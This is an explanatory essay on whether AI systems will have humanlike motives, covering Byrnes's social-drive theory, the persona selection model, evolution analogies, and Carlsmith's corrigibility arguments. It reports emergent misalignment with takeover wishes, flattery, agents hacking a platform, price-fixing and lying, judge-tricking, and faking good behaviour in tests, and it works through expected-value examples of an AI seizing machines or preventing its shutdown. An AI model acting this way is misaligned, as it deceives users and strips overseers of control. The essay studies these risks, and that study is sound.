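Neuroscientists have good evidence that the hypothalamus contains circuits for social drives, such as one that makes isolation unpleasant for mice. According to Asterisk, they have also found laughter circuits in experiments on tickled rats. Nobody has found the compassion / spite circuit, and Byrnes says that the neurons he expects to mark somebody as friend or enemy are "not yet known to science". He guesses, by analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness, that they form two groups that inhibit each other. He also guesses that these are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied.

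The Thought Assessors are somewhat better supported because they resemble known forms of learning, but Asterisk calls the details far from validated. Byrnes also concedes that compassion and norm-following could just as well come from two, three or seven circuits as from one.

He presents the theory as unfinished. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, he aims only to illustrate the kind of algorithm that researchers should look for. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier account of social drives, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. His willingness to revise the theory is to his credit, but the revisions are also a reason not to rely on the current version yet.

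### If AI learns differently, or for different rewards

Shard theory assumes that human learning and AI training are alike enough for similar rewards to produce similar values. Different learning rules could undermine this assumption, because the way a rule assigns credit determines what a reward teaches. If a broadcast dopamine signal follows the classmate's smile, it strengthens whatever was active in the girl's brain at the time, possibly including her enjoyment of his company. Backpropagation is more precise, so it might teach a narrower lesson, such as which words produce smiles. This is speculation, and the difference might be small. But Raugel and colleagues found that brains and deep networks probably learn by different mechanisms, so it is unsafe to assume that the same reward produces the same value in both.

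Byrnes objects that unrewarded desires fade, but this assumes a brain that never stops learning. A language model normally stops learning once it is released, so kindness that had generalized from training would not fade through disuse. This difference would help the shard theorists, although the kindness could still fade during a long period of reinforcement learning that didn't reward it.

Different rewards are a more serious problem. A child's rewards come from food, warmth, company and smiles, while an assistant's come mostly from ratings and completed tasks. Shard theory itself implies that different rewards build different values. Human development would still show that a learner can come to care about things in the world, which is encouraging, but not that an AI will care about the same things as people.

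Byrnes's argument depends less on how today's AI works, because he is writing about a hypothetical brain-like AGI that is assumed to learn as the cortex does. He acknowledges that the argument mostly stops applying if powerful AI descends from current language models. The argument requires a reward function that can respond to the system's thoughts about people, which programmers might be able to build in ordinary software without imitating dendrites or dopamine.

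His argument also doesn't require AIs to have humanlike rewards already, since his point is that they lack them. It would be weakened much more if his account of the human drives were wrong, because programmers would then be copying a mechanism that isn't what makes people kind. The mechanism's dependence on arousal, for example, may not transfer to AIs. An AI has no racing heart, so programmers would have to choose some other measure of how much each person matters to it.

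### Byrnes's warnings about copying human drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers managed to install Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward in a brain-like AGI. He warns against copying human drives slavishly, because human instincts have only ever worked in creatures that grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and an AI would not. Many of the instincts are also undesirable. He would leave out the two rewards that apply to enemies, but he isn't sure this is possible. People may understand another person's anger partly by briefly simulating it, and an AI without anger might not be able to do so.

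Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous. An AI that only wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In people, Approval Reward restrains this impulse, because most of us would be ashamed to override somebody's wishes to make them happy. So the AI would need both rewards in the right proportions, and Byrnes doesn't know what those are. He also worries that even with both rewards, an AI with a strong desire for human pleasure could gradually change social norms until nobody objected to the drips.

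An AI with Approval Reward will flatter people if it wants their approval now, and may brainwash them if it wants their approval eventually. Letting it admire only carefully chosen people wouldn't solve this, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

Another question is whom the drives apply to. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, which reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria. Responses to anything in between vary, and depend partly on what people want to feel. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, which motivates people to help, but also to look away or decide that the sufferer doesn't count. An AI could likewise decide that humans don't count, or waste resources on the welfare of objects such as teddy bears.

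The most worrying possibility is that human decency depends on the chance of getting caught, because a superintelligent AI could be certain that it wouldn't be. Byrnes, who is scrupulous about honesty, noticed that he imagines being found out when he is tempted to lie. On reflection, though, he noticed that he dreads being caught in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that he cares about being honest as well as about his reputation, and that some motives of this kind would survive a great imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. One unusually honest person's introspection is weak evidence for this. There is little historical evidence to add, because even dictators have depended on other people's cooperation.

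Byrnes suggests that the right way might start with a drive that has nothing to do with other people. Somebody who hates being confused will tend to admire people who explain things clearly, and Approval Reward could then make them proud of being clear and truthful themselves. Byrnes thinks this is how he came to care about honesty. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it had found, whether or not they liked it. The plan relies on an interaction between drives that he can't yet explain in detail. Although it is his favourite of the options he considers, he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

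## Arguments from training on human text

A language model learns to predict text written by and about people, and this might make it humanlike even if nothing inside it works like a brain. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all Anthropic researchers, give a detailed version of this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They concede that a language model's architecture is very different from a brain's, and that its training is quite unlike evolution or human learning. Their argument relies on similarity that comes from the training data. It requires an AI to learn the characters, motives and habits that human writing describes, but not to have the cells or learning rules that produce them in people.

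### How post-training might select a character

To predict how a story continues, a model needs to represent what the characters know and want. In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, which a pretrained Claude model helped write, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

According to the persona selection model, the Assistant that users talk to is another such character. In pretraining, the language model learns to simulate a huge number of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. The language model is then like an author who writes the Assistant as a character. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the author but reasonable to attribute them to the character, just as readers can discuss why David let Linda down.

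The theory implies that developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions hidden should train it to say that it can't share them, not to deny knowing of any. Both replies keep the secret, but the denial is a lie, and the theory predicts that training on it would make the Assistant more likely to lie in general.

### Evidence from changes in training

The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. After researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, it expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant. On their account, training makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would give that answer to that request.

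The calculation works like Bayes' rule. Say that a helpful character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 50%. With these invented numbers, a few examples are enough to change which character is most likely:

| The Assistant is | Before training | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 95% | 42% | 2% | under 1% |
| careless | 4% | 36% | 38% | 20% |
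| malicious | 1% | 22% | 60% | 80% |

If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, all three characters would write it, so the examples give almost no evidence about which one the Assistant is. Consistent with this, when researchers added such a request to the same training examples, a technique they call inoculation prompting, the model no longer became broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare training without the request to praising a child for bullying, and training with it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

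The table also shows a weakness in the theory. If careless people write this kind of code more often than malicious people do, the same calculation predicts that the Assistant will become a careless programmer who wishes nobody harm. Without an independent estimate of these probabilities, the theory could have explained either result. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Few people today use those names, so a character who uses them is probably from that period.

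Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text. More descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the finished assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. This is good evidence that an assistant's character depends partly on the text it learned from.

### Evidence from inside the model and from its behaviour

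If post-training selects an existing character, the model should represent the Assistant with patterns of activity that it already used for other characters. Several studies that Marks and colleagues review found this. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one pattern became more active after narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. Misbehaviour increased when researchers strengthened the pattern and decreased when they suppressed it. The pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another team found a direction in models' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, and it already existed before post-training.

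Post-training adds some new representations, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues warn that the evidence for reuse may look stronger than it is, because reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones.

Assistants also describe themselves as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, answered a question about sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. These slips show that the text comes from people, but the sugar answer might only repeat a common phrase. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour while playing Pokémon is more informative. It sometimes expressed panic, and its reasoning got worse when it did. Nobody had an obvious reason to train it to do that, so it probably learned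 the pattern from descriptions of panicking people.

Some mistakes look far less human, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute them to the author's limitations, since a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a scientist who thinks so too. That is plausible, but very little can count against the theory if humanlike behaviour supports it and unhumanlike behaviour is dismissed as a bug. Predictions made before an experiment would test the theory better than explanations made afterwards.

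### The coin-flip experiment

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They took five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 especially liked and five that it especially disliked, according to Anthropic's earlier tests. They then wrote messages in which a user offers one liked and one disliked task and flips a coin to choose between them. Each message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. Using every pairing, with heads and tails assigned both ways, gave 50 messages.

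In one message, heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Counting only these two continuations, the liked task had a probability of 0.88/0.89, or about 99%. The model favoured the liked tasks across the 50 messages, whereas the pretrained model it was based on typically gave each outcome about 50%. A bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the difference, because each pair of tasks also appeared with heads and tails swapped.

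A neutral simulator should have stayed near 50%, since the user is speaking and nothing suggests that the coin is biased. Marks and colleagues see several possible explanations. The language model may have acquired its own preferences that mirror the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. Or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes. The example also suggests a more modest explanation. Post-training may have made the model avoid any text likely to lead to a poisoning program, which would be a preference about text rather than a goal in the world.

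### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. In one picture they describe, the language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing the Assistant as a mask. The shoggoth has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves those goals. In the other, the language model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. The operating system, like the laws of physics, has no goals.

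If the Assistant is the only source of goals, developers mainly have to give one character good intentions. Any dangerous motives would be familiar ones, such as ambition or resentment, and researchers could look for them using examples from human text. If there is a shoggoth, researchers could understand the Assistant perfectly and still be surprised by what the system does.

Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers reward it for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying. A lie detector designed to find dishonest characters would miss this deception.

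Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect something close to the operating system picture. Evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers, and training probably also tends to reuse what is already there. A pretrained model can already simulate people pursuing many different goals, so adapting one of these simulated people is easier than building a new agent from nothing. But reinforcement learning can also build an agent from nothing. Programs that started with random weights and saw no human games have become better than people at chess and Go.

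Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for a model to develop goals that belong to no character. Their impression, not based on measurement, was that the theory had not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Byrnes, whose theory of human social drives appears in the previous section, thinks the balance between imitation and reinforcement largely determines how humanlike a model will be. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), he argues imitation still supplies most of what language models can do. Suppose a random network has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task, imitation raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Imitation has then doubled the chance of success about 322 times, and reinforcement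 learning about 10 times. Reinforcement learning still matters a great deal in practice, because it turns a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

He also points to the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Imitation keeps this reasoning close to ordinary language. Reinforcement usually rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning of a model shaped mainly by reinforcement should drift towards gibberish. Current models' reasoning has become somewhat odd, but people can still read most of it.

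Byrnes expects the two kinds of learning to have opposite effects on alignment. Imitation reproduces the range of human behaviour, including the bad parts. Reinforcement strengthens any behaviour that gets a high score, whatever means it uses. The more reinforcement developers use, the more it should dilute the niceness a model got from people.

His follow-up, *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), links each kind of training to a typical kind of misbehaviour:

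| What training rewards | Typical misbehaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| predicting the next token | human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| approval from people | flattery | GPT-4o |
| passing an automatic check | pursuing the literal goal ruthlessly | OpenAI agents that hacked the platform Hugging Face in 2026 |
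| approval from another language model | tricking the judge when a task is hard | lying and cheating that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described |

Byrnes says that language models aren't his main expertise and he relies on other people's reports of them. His classification is useful, but it is hard to use it to tell a humanlike character from an alien optimizer. One commenter recognized all four failures in children and students. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Either reinforcement or good imitation of a dishonest trader might have produced that behaviour.

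The table also covers only the immediate source of the behaviour. As Byrnes acknowledges, a model trained to imitate another model's ruthless solutions will learn to be ruthless. The argument from human text therefore weakens as more of the training text comes from machines.

The best objection to Byrnes's July argument is that some information matters far more for alignment than the rest. A commenter pointed out that knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but has no bearing on alignment, while a change of goals might take very little information and be all that matters. Byrnes mostly agreed, and added that pretraining supplies some goals too, since a model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat will act on that plan once it can use tools.

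The commenter could imagine reinforcement producing either a ruthless sociopath with a few leftover human habits or an eager human who has ruthless instincts but doesn't endorse them on reflection. Nobody has a good way to predict how much reinforcement it would take to get from one to the other. Byrnes thinks reinforcement has contributed little so far, so he finds it a bad sign that obvious problems have already appeared.

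### Drexler's objection to the animal comparison

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler objects to assuming that a capable AI must resemble an animal. Animals preserve themselves and compete for resources because evolution removed the ones that didn't. AI development selects weights, designs and training methods for being useful to people, and a system's own survival isn't part of the objective. Drexler thinks breeding dogs and cattle is a closer comparison than evolution in the wild. He expects AI by default to respond to tasks people give it, without having aims of its own, and he worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways.

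This is a good reason not to infer a survival drive from intelligence alone. But Drexler accepts that models can learn patterns of self-preservation and power-seeking from text by humans, who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce them in contexts that elicit them. He calls this the mimicry channel, and considers such patterns easier to change than a basic drive because they depend on context. His view is therefore compatible with the persona selection model, which also traces humanlike behaviour to human text.

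In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes responds to the hope that an AI won't want anything. Byrnes argues that people want AIs that can carry out long, difficult projects, which require explicit goals. The moon landing, for example, happened because some people wanted it to. If a method produces systems without long-term goals, Byrnes expects researchers to keep working until they have fixed that "problem".

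Drexler would divide such a project among systems that plan, carry out and check the work, with people making the decisions. He claims only that safe arrangements like this exist, which is easier to defend than the claim that every capable AI will become dangerous. Developers may still not choose them, especially if an independent agent is cheaper or faster.

### What keeps a trait in place

Even if the persona selection model is right about today's assistants, a model can imitate a human trait without having the mechanism that keeps the trait stable in people. An honest person who is tempted to lie usually feels some resistance. Byrnes attributes this partly to Approval Reward, which makes people care how others would see them. In the comments on his August post, he argues that innate drives exert this kind of pressure practically every waking second. A language model has no known equivalent.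 It produces honest statements because they are the most likely ones for an honest character, and anything that makes other statements more likely can change the character.

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model also shows how easily a model's character can change. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes say they want to take over the world, whereas a person who took a job writing such code would not normally start wanting that. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can pull a model away from the Assistant character, and that a reply that begins by agreeing to a harmful request tends to continue that way. Asking a model to repeat one word many times has also made it stop playing the Assistant and produce text resembling its pretraining data.

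However, people also write about steadfastness, so a good simulation of a stubbornly honest person should be stubborn too. A released model also normally no longer learns, so years of temptation won't wear it down as they might a person. Imitation may therefore be enough in familiar situations. It is less reliable during further reinforcement learning, or in situations no human has been in, such as working with thousands of copies of oneself. Marks and colleagues suggest writing new role models for such cases, and see Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to do so.

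Brains also imitate differently. Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does, whereas a child can hear many lies without becoming a liar. If Byrnes is right that children mostly copy people they admire, then children's own drives help select what they imitate throughout childhood. For a language model, developers make that selection. Artificial networks' lack of dendrites and astrocytes matters here only if such drives require them.

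An experiment could test whether an assistant needs a continuing drive to stay kind. Researchers could take two copies of a kind assistant and train both on a long series of automatically checked tasks in which kindness doesn't affect the score. One copy would also get a reward whenever a detector found concern for people in its internal activity. If only the copy without this reward became callous, that would mean imitation had made the assistant kind but hadn't given it a way to stay kind. The detector would be the weak point, because the rewarded copy might learn to trigger it without caring about anyone. As Byrnes notes, a system that maximizes the output of a learned classifier tends to find bizarre ways to do so.

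## Arguments from evolution and from alien motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect trained AIs to have strange motives no matter how much human text they learn from. Their best-known reason is the argument from evolution, which they make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favored reproduction but produced a species that uses birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training AIs to get good scores will likewise produce AIs that want something else.

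Their other example is that humans evolved a taste for sugar, which provides energy, and then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, quotes its warning that an AI might act subservient while it is weak and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". This substitute would satisfy the AI's drives without giving people what they wanted from the AI.

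### A comparison between optimizers

The analogy between evolution and training compares two ways of shaping a mind and does not involve cells. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust a system's inner parameters according to its outward results. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, whatever those carriers want. Training likewise strengthens whatever lowers the loss, so several different motives could do equally well. The similarity premise is that both processes act on behaviour and leave open which motive lies behind it, and this would still hold if artificial networks had dendrites.

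Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs differ deeply from evolved animals. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, they advise caution with biological analogies, "not because transistors are so different from biochemicals" but because gradient descent is so different from natural selection. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, each one of four letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much.

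Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the limited space in the genome helped to make people honest. Suppose a general inclination to honesty takes 100 bits of genetic information, and a guide to lying safely takes 20 bits for each of 50 situations, or 1,000 bits. If only 500 bits are available, only the inclination fits. A large network has room for both, so they expect that gradient descent would produce different values from evolution, even in the environment where humans evolved.

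Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, doubts the underlying claim about simplicity. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he says that gradient descent has a strong bias towards simple solutions, and that he wouldn't know whether evolution or gradient descent would find the simpler solution if both trained the same network. A network with extra room would still learn the guide to safe lying only if some lies scored well in training, which is likely when the people or models judging its answers can't check everything.

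### Pope's objection to the analogy

Pope's main objection is that the analogy matches evolution with the wrong part of AI training. He divides every learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | Humans | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | genome | training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | connections in the brain | weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | brain activity | network activity |

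Evolution works on the first row, while gradient descent works directly on the second. What a person learns is lost when they die, except for what they pass on through culture. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second. At that rate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

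Pope disputes the common analogy that treats the ancestral environment as humanity's training and the modern world as its deployment. He says these are two separate training runs, because a person alive today learned from modern experiences from the start, rather than learning to live on the savannah and then moving to a city. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more in behavior than one system does in two settings, so he thinks the analogy makes AI training look less reliable than it is.

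On this view, a taste for ice cream is an ordinary result of reinforcement learning. A child eats some, innate circuits produce a reward, and the child wants more. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

Pope also points out that ancestral humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution couldn't select for rewards that would make people value it. He compares selecting for such rewards to directing a plane to an airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. An AI, by contrast, will probably have a concept of human values while its developers are still training it. He concludes that learning within a lifetime is a much better guide to AI than evolution is.

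### The strongest answer to Pope

The strongest answer is to accept Pope's table and argue that if the genome corresponds to the training code, evolution corresponds to the programmers, since both set up a learning process without writing the finished mind. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a version of this argument from Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, in which an intelligent designer, Ev, sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years.

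Suppose Ev wanted people to eat well and have children, so Ev gave them a liking for sweet food and sex, then went away. On returning, Ev would find that people had invented sucralose and condoms, which let them enjoy sweetness without nourishment and sex without having children. The rewards would have worked as Pope describes the whole time, but nobody would have been there to correct them when these inventions changed which behaviour they encouraged. Telling Ev not to reward bad behaviour would be good advice, but Ev could not have followed it while away.

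The evolution analogy fits an AI that learns by itself for a long time from rewards its developers chose in advance. It doesn't fit today's assistants well, because developers can test them between rounds of training and usually stop changing their weights after release. How well the analogy fits future AIs therefore depends on how much they learn without developers stepping in, and hardly at all on whether their units resemble neurons. Byrnes himself wrote an essay called *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*.

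Some of the original worry also remains if AI training resembles learning within a lifetime. An AI rewarded for satisfying users might come to care about the users, as shard theory suggests, or only about their ratings. Pope's comparison makes the first outcome easier to believe but doesn't rule out the second. It mostly removes the reason to expect a gap as wide as the one between evolution's selection for reproduction and humans' use of contraception.

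*Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient Descent* proposes that training is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, and Eric Drexler suggests the same. A breeder, unlike natural selection, can decide not to breed from a dog that bites. But breeders also select by behaviour, so they could still breed from a dog that bites only when it is alone with a child.

### The alien-motives argument, premise by premise

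An AI could have strange motives even if evolution is a poor analogy. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, examines this possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He reconstructs the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book roughly as follows:

1. AIs built with anything like current methods will have a complex tangle of alien drives that happened to produce high scores in training.
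2. The world that such an AI would most want is nearly worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and reshape it to suit those drives.

If all three are true, building superintelligence with current methods leads to a nearly worthless world. The second premise relies on an older idea, the fragility of value, which holds that pursuing slightly wrong values with enormous power leads to a terrible outcome. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single pleasant moment. The third premise assumes that nobody could stop the AI.

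A difference in computation could support only the first premise, and *Human Values Are Contingent* offers one way it might. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early primates predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, and that they came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling. This would explain why people wince when they see somebody drop a rock on their toe. The shortcut worked because the primates had the same kind of brain. An AI has no toes and no pain nerves, so it has to learn about humans as something unlike itself.

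If this is right, empathy depended on primates being like each other, and two machines without dendrites could be alike too. Language models might also come to resemble people in some ways. A primate used itself to model others, whereas a language model first learns to model people, and according to the persona selection model, its assistant character is built from what it learned. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require getting drunk. That is true, but post-training might turn a predicted motive into one that guides the assistant's actions.

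They also compare minds with arms. A biological arm needs blood, but a robot arm works without it, so an AI might likewise do its work without kindness. The example also supports the opposite possibility, since a robot arm can pick up a cup as a human arm does. Different mechanisms can produce the same result if somebody designs or trains them to. Humanlike brain mechanisms also don't guarantee kindness, since lions have neurons, dendrites and dopamine and routinely kill the cubs of other lions.

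Different computation removes one reason to expect humanlike motives, but it doesn't show that the motives will be alien. The closest to direct support is an experiment by Tugsbayar and colleagues, in which brainlike feedback made networks favour pictures over sounds, but this was a preference between senses rather than a motive. The differences in history and reward are better evidence for the first premise. Human ancestors needed allies and mates, while an AI learns from text and artificial tasks. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that sufficient intelligence would bring empathy.

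Carlsmith isn't sure that the first premise is true. Pretraining gives AIs concepts such as honesty early, and fairly basic methods have produced assistants that behave well in many situations they weren't trained on. He complains that pessimists count Bing's strange behaviour in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many chatbots that behaved normally as evidence that it is easier.

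But Carlsmith still finds the premise plausible. In transcripts from a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, a model considering whether to cheat wrote phrases such as "they parted disclaim marinade". He says it is unclear how to interpret this, though it gave him the impression of a strange and possibly treacherous mind. He had not seen an AI go rogue specifically in pursuit of an alien long-term goal. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 are not clearly an example, since Byrnes attributes the attack to ruthless pursuit of a literal goal.

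### Can an AI with alien motives be safe?

Carlsmith's main response is that the argument sets the wrong standard. An AI that rules the universe, which Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, would need almost exactly the right values, but Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build one at this stage. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, without resisting shutdown or seizing power. Researchers often call this property corrigibility, and he argues that an AI could have it without humanlike motives.

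Carlsmith compares this with image classification. An adversarial image can make a classifier label a gorilla as a school bus, but the classifier can still be reliable enough for everyday use, including on pictures unlike those in its training data. He then compares finding the pictures that contain cats and choosing one of them with finding the actions that fit a person's instructions and choosing one of those. If an AI with alien processing can pick out cat pictures well enough, it might also pick out suitable actions well enough.

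It therefore matters whether an AI is alien in its behaviour or only in its internal workings. Carlsmith judges human-likeness by a system's overall behaviour, not by whether its circuits work as a brain's do. Even strange behaviour would be disastrous only if it were dangerous and occurred on inputs the AI actually receives. For example, an AI that responded to an odd request by reciting recipes would be failing harmlessly.

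Carlsmith also imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference might never matter. Two honest people can disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying, and both still refuse to commit fraud.

Carlsmith thinks small errors in an AI's concept of something like honesty do less damage when the AI uses the concept to filter its actions than when it tries to maximize it. On his account, an honest agent rejects an action because it is a lie, even if telling one lie now would prevent five later, rather than searching for the most honest possible world. He compares this to images of cats, where recognizing an unusual cat is easier than producing the most catlike image possible. In a December 2025 talk, he said nobody had yet made a good argument for the "fragility of corrigibility", the claim that slightly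 wrong motives would make an AI dangerously disobedient.

A questioner at the talk raised what may be the best objection to the comparison, that an image classifier doesn't search for anything. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves 1 plan in 1,000. If an AI picks an approved plan at random, the plan will almost always be fine. But if it compares 10,000 plans and picks the most profitable approved one, about 10 will have been wrongly approved. Those may well be the most profitable because they involve deception, so the AI could choose a bad plan nearly every time.

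Carlsmith agrees that search is a reason to worry. His essay calls this danger the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that is forbidden to lie finds another harmful route that doesn't count as lying. He hopes that developers can block enough of these routes, and points out that an AI with perfectly human ideals of honesty would face the same problem. His point is a fair answer to the claim that alienness is what makes AI so dangerous, but it does little to show that powerful AIs in general would be safe.

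His other reservations are also serious. An AI with alien motives is harder to predict, because people can't use their own reactions to guess what it will do in a new case. An AI might also fake good behaviour during tests, which an image classifier never does. An occasional mistake is far more acceptable in a program that sorts photographs than in one that could help destroy the world.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities for harm people can still restrict. These AIs could help researchers understand motives better or find another way of building AI. He wants developers to finish raising an AI's abilities before they test it, and then to give it more freedom without also making it smarter. He thinks relying on superintelligences with alien drives is extremely dangerous and wants people to try very hard to avoid it.

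### Reasons to seek power that need no likeness to humans

*The Selfish Machine* considers the idea that creatures shaped by natural selection may have evolved a desire to dominate. An AI without that history might have no such desire. Instrumental convergence is a different argument for why an AI would seek power, and it doesn't depend on that desire. It is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal.

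Suppose an AI produces one unit a day, and could stop production for 30 days to take over extra machines that would double its output. If it cares only about the next week, the takeover can't increase its output. If it cares about the next ten years, working normally produces 3,650 units, while taking over the machines first produces 2 × 3,620 = 7,240. If it were shut down after a year, it would produce at most 670. The calculation is the same whether the units are paperclips or vaccine doses.

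An AI can have reasons to seek power without feeling ambition or fearing death, so it makes no difference whether it has dendrites, dopamine or anything like a hypothalamus. Humanlike values wouldn't remove those reasons either. Carlsmith notes that they apply even to an AI with perfect values, since it could do more good with more power.

But the argument assumes that the AI cares about outcomes over a period long enough for power to be useful, has a realistic way of getting power, and has no motive strong enough to hold it back. In the example, an AI that refused to take machines without permission would accept staying at 3,650 units.

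Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first of these assumptions to hold almost by accident, because an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that can't be fully satisfied and that more matter and energy would always help satisfy further. If each of 50 drives independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Carlsmith replies that they haven't shown that an AI will have so many separate drives, and that even if it does, some interest in power isn't enough to make it attempt a takeover.

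Carlsmith lists several things that would affect an AI's decision whether to try to take over, including how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the methods required, and how bad it would be to fail. For example, success might be worth 5 to the AI and failure −2, with its dislike of the methods subtracting 1 either way. With a 10% chance of success, the expected value of trying is 0.5 − 1.8 − 1 = −2.3, so the AI has no reason to try. With a 99% chance, it is 4.95 − 0.02 − 1 = 3.93. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something like the second case, in which trying to take over has little downside.

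Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful agents will develop one consistent set of preferences over outcomes, because inconsistent agents can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. If so, an agent's mere dislike of certain actions might not last. Carlsmith doubts that this pressure is strong, because such losses may be small in practice, and because charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to a person's success than immunity to clever sequences of bets.

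He worries more that developers will create long-term goals on purpose, because people want AIs that can carry out long projects, a point Byrnes also makes. Such a goal might last only as long as the instruction does, and the AI needn't care about the whole future of the universe. But an AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years still has a reason to prevent its shutdown in the second year, and its developers have to make sure that it cares more about the instruction not to prevent shutdown than about making money.
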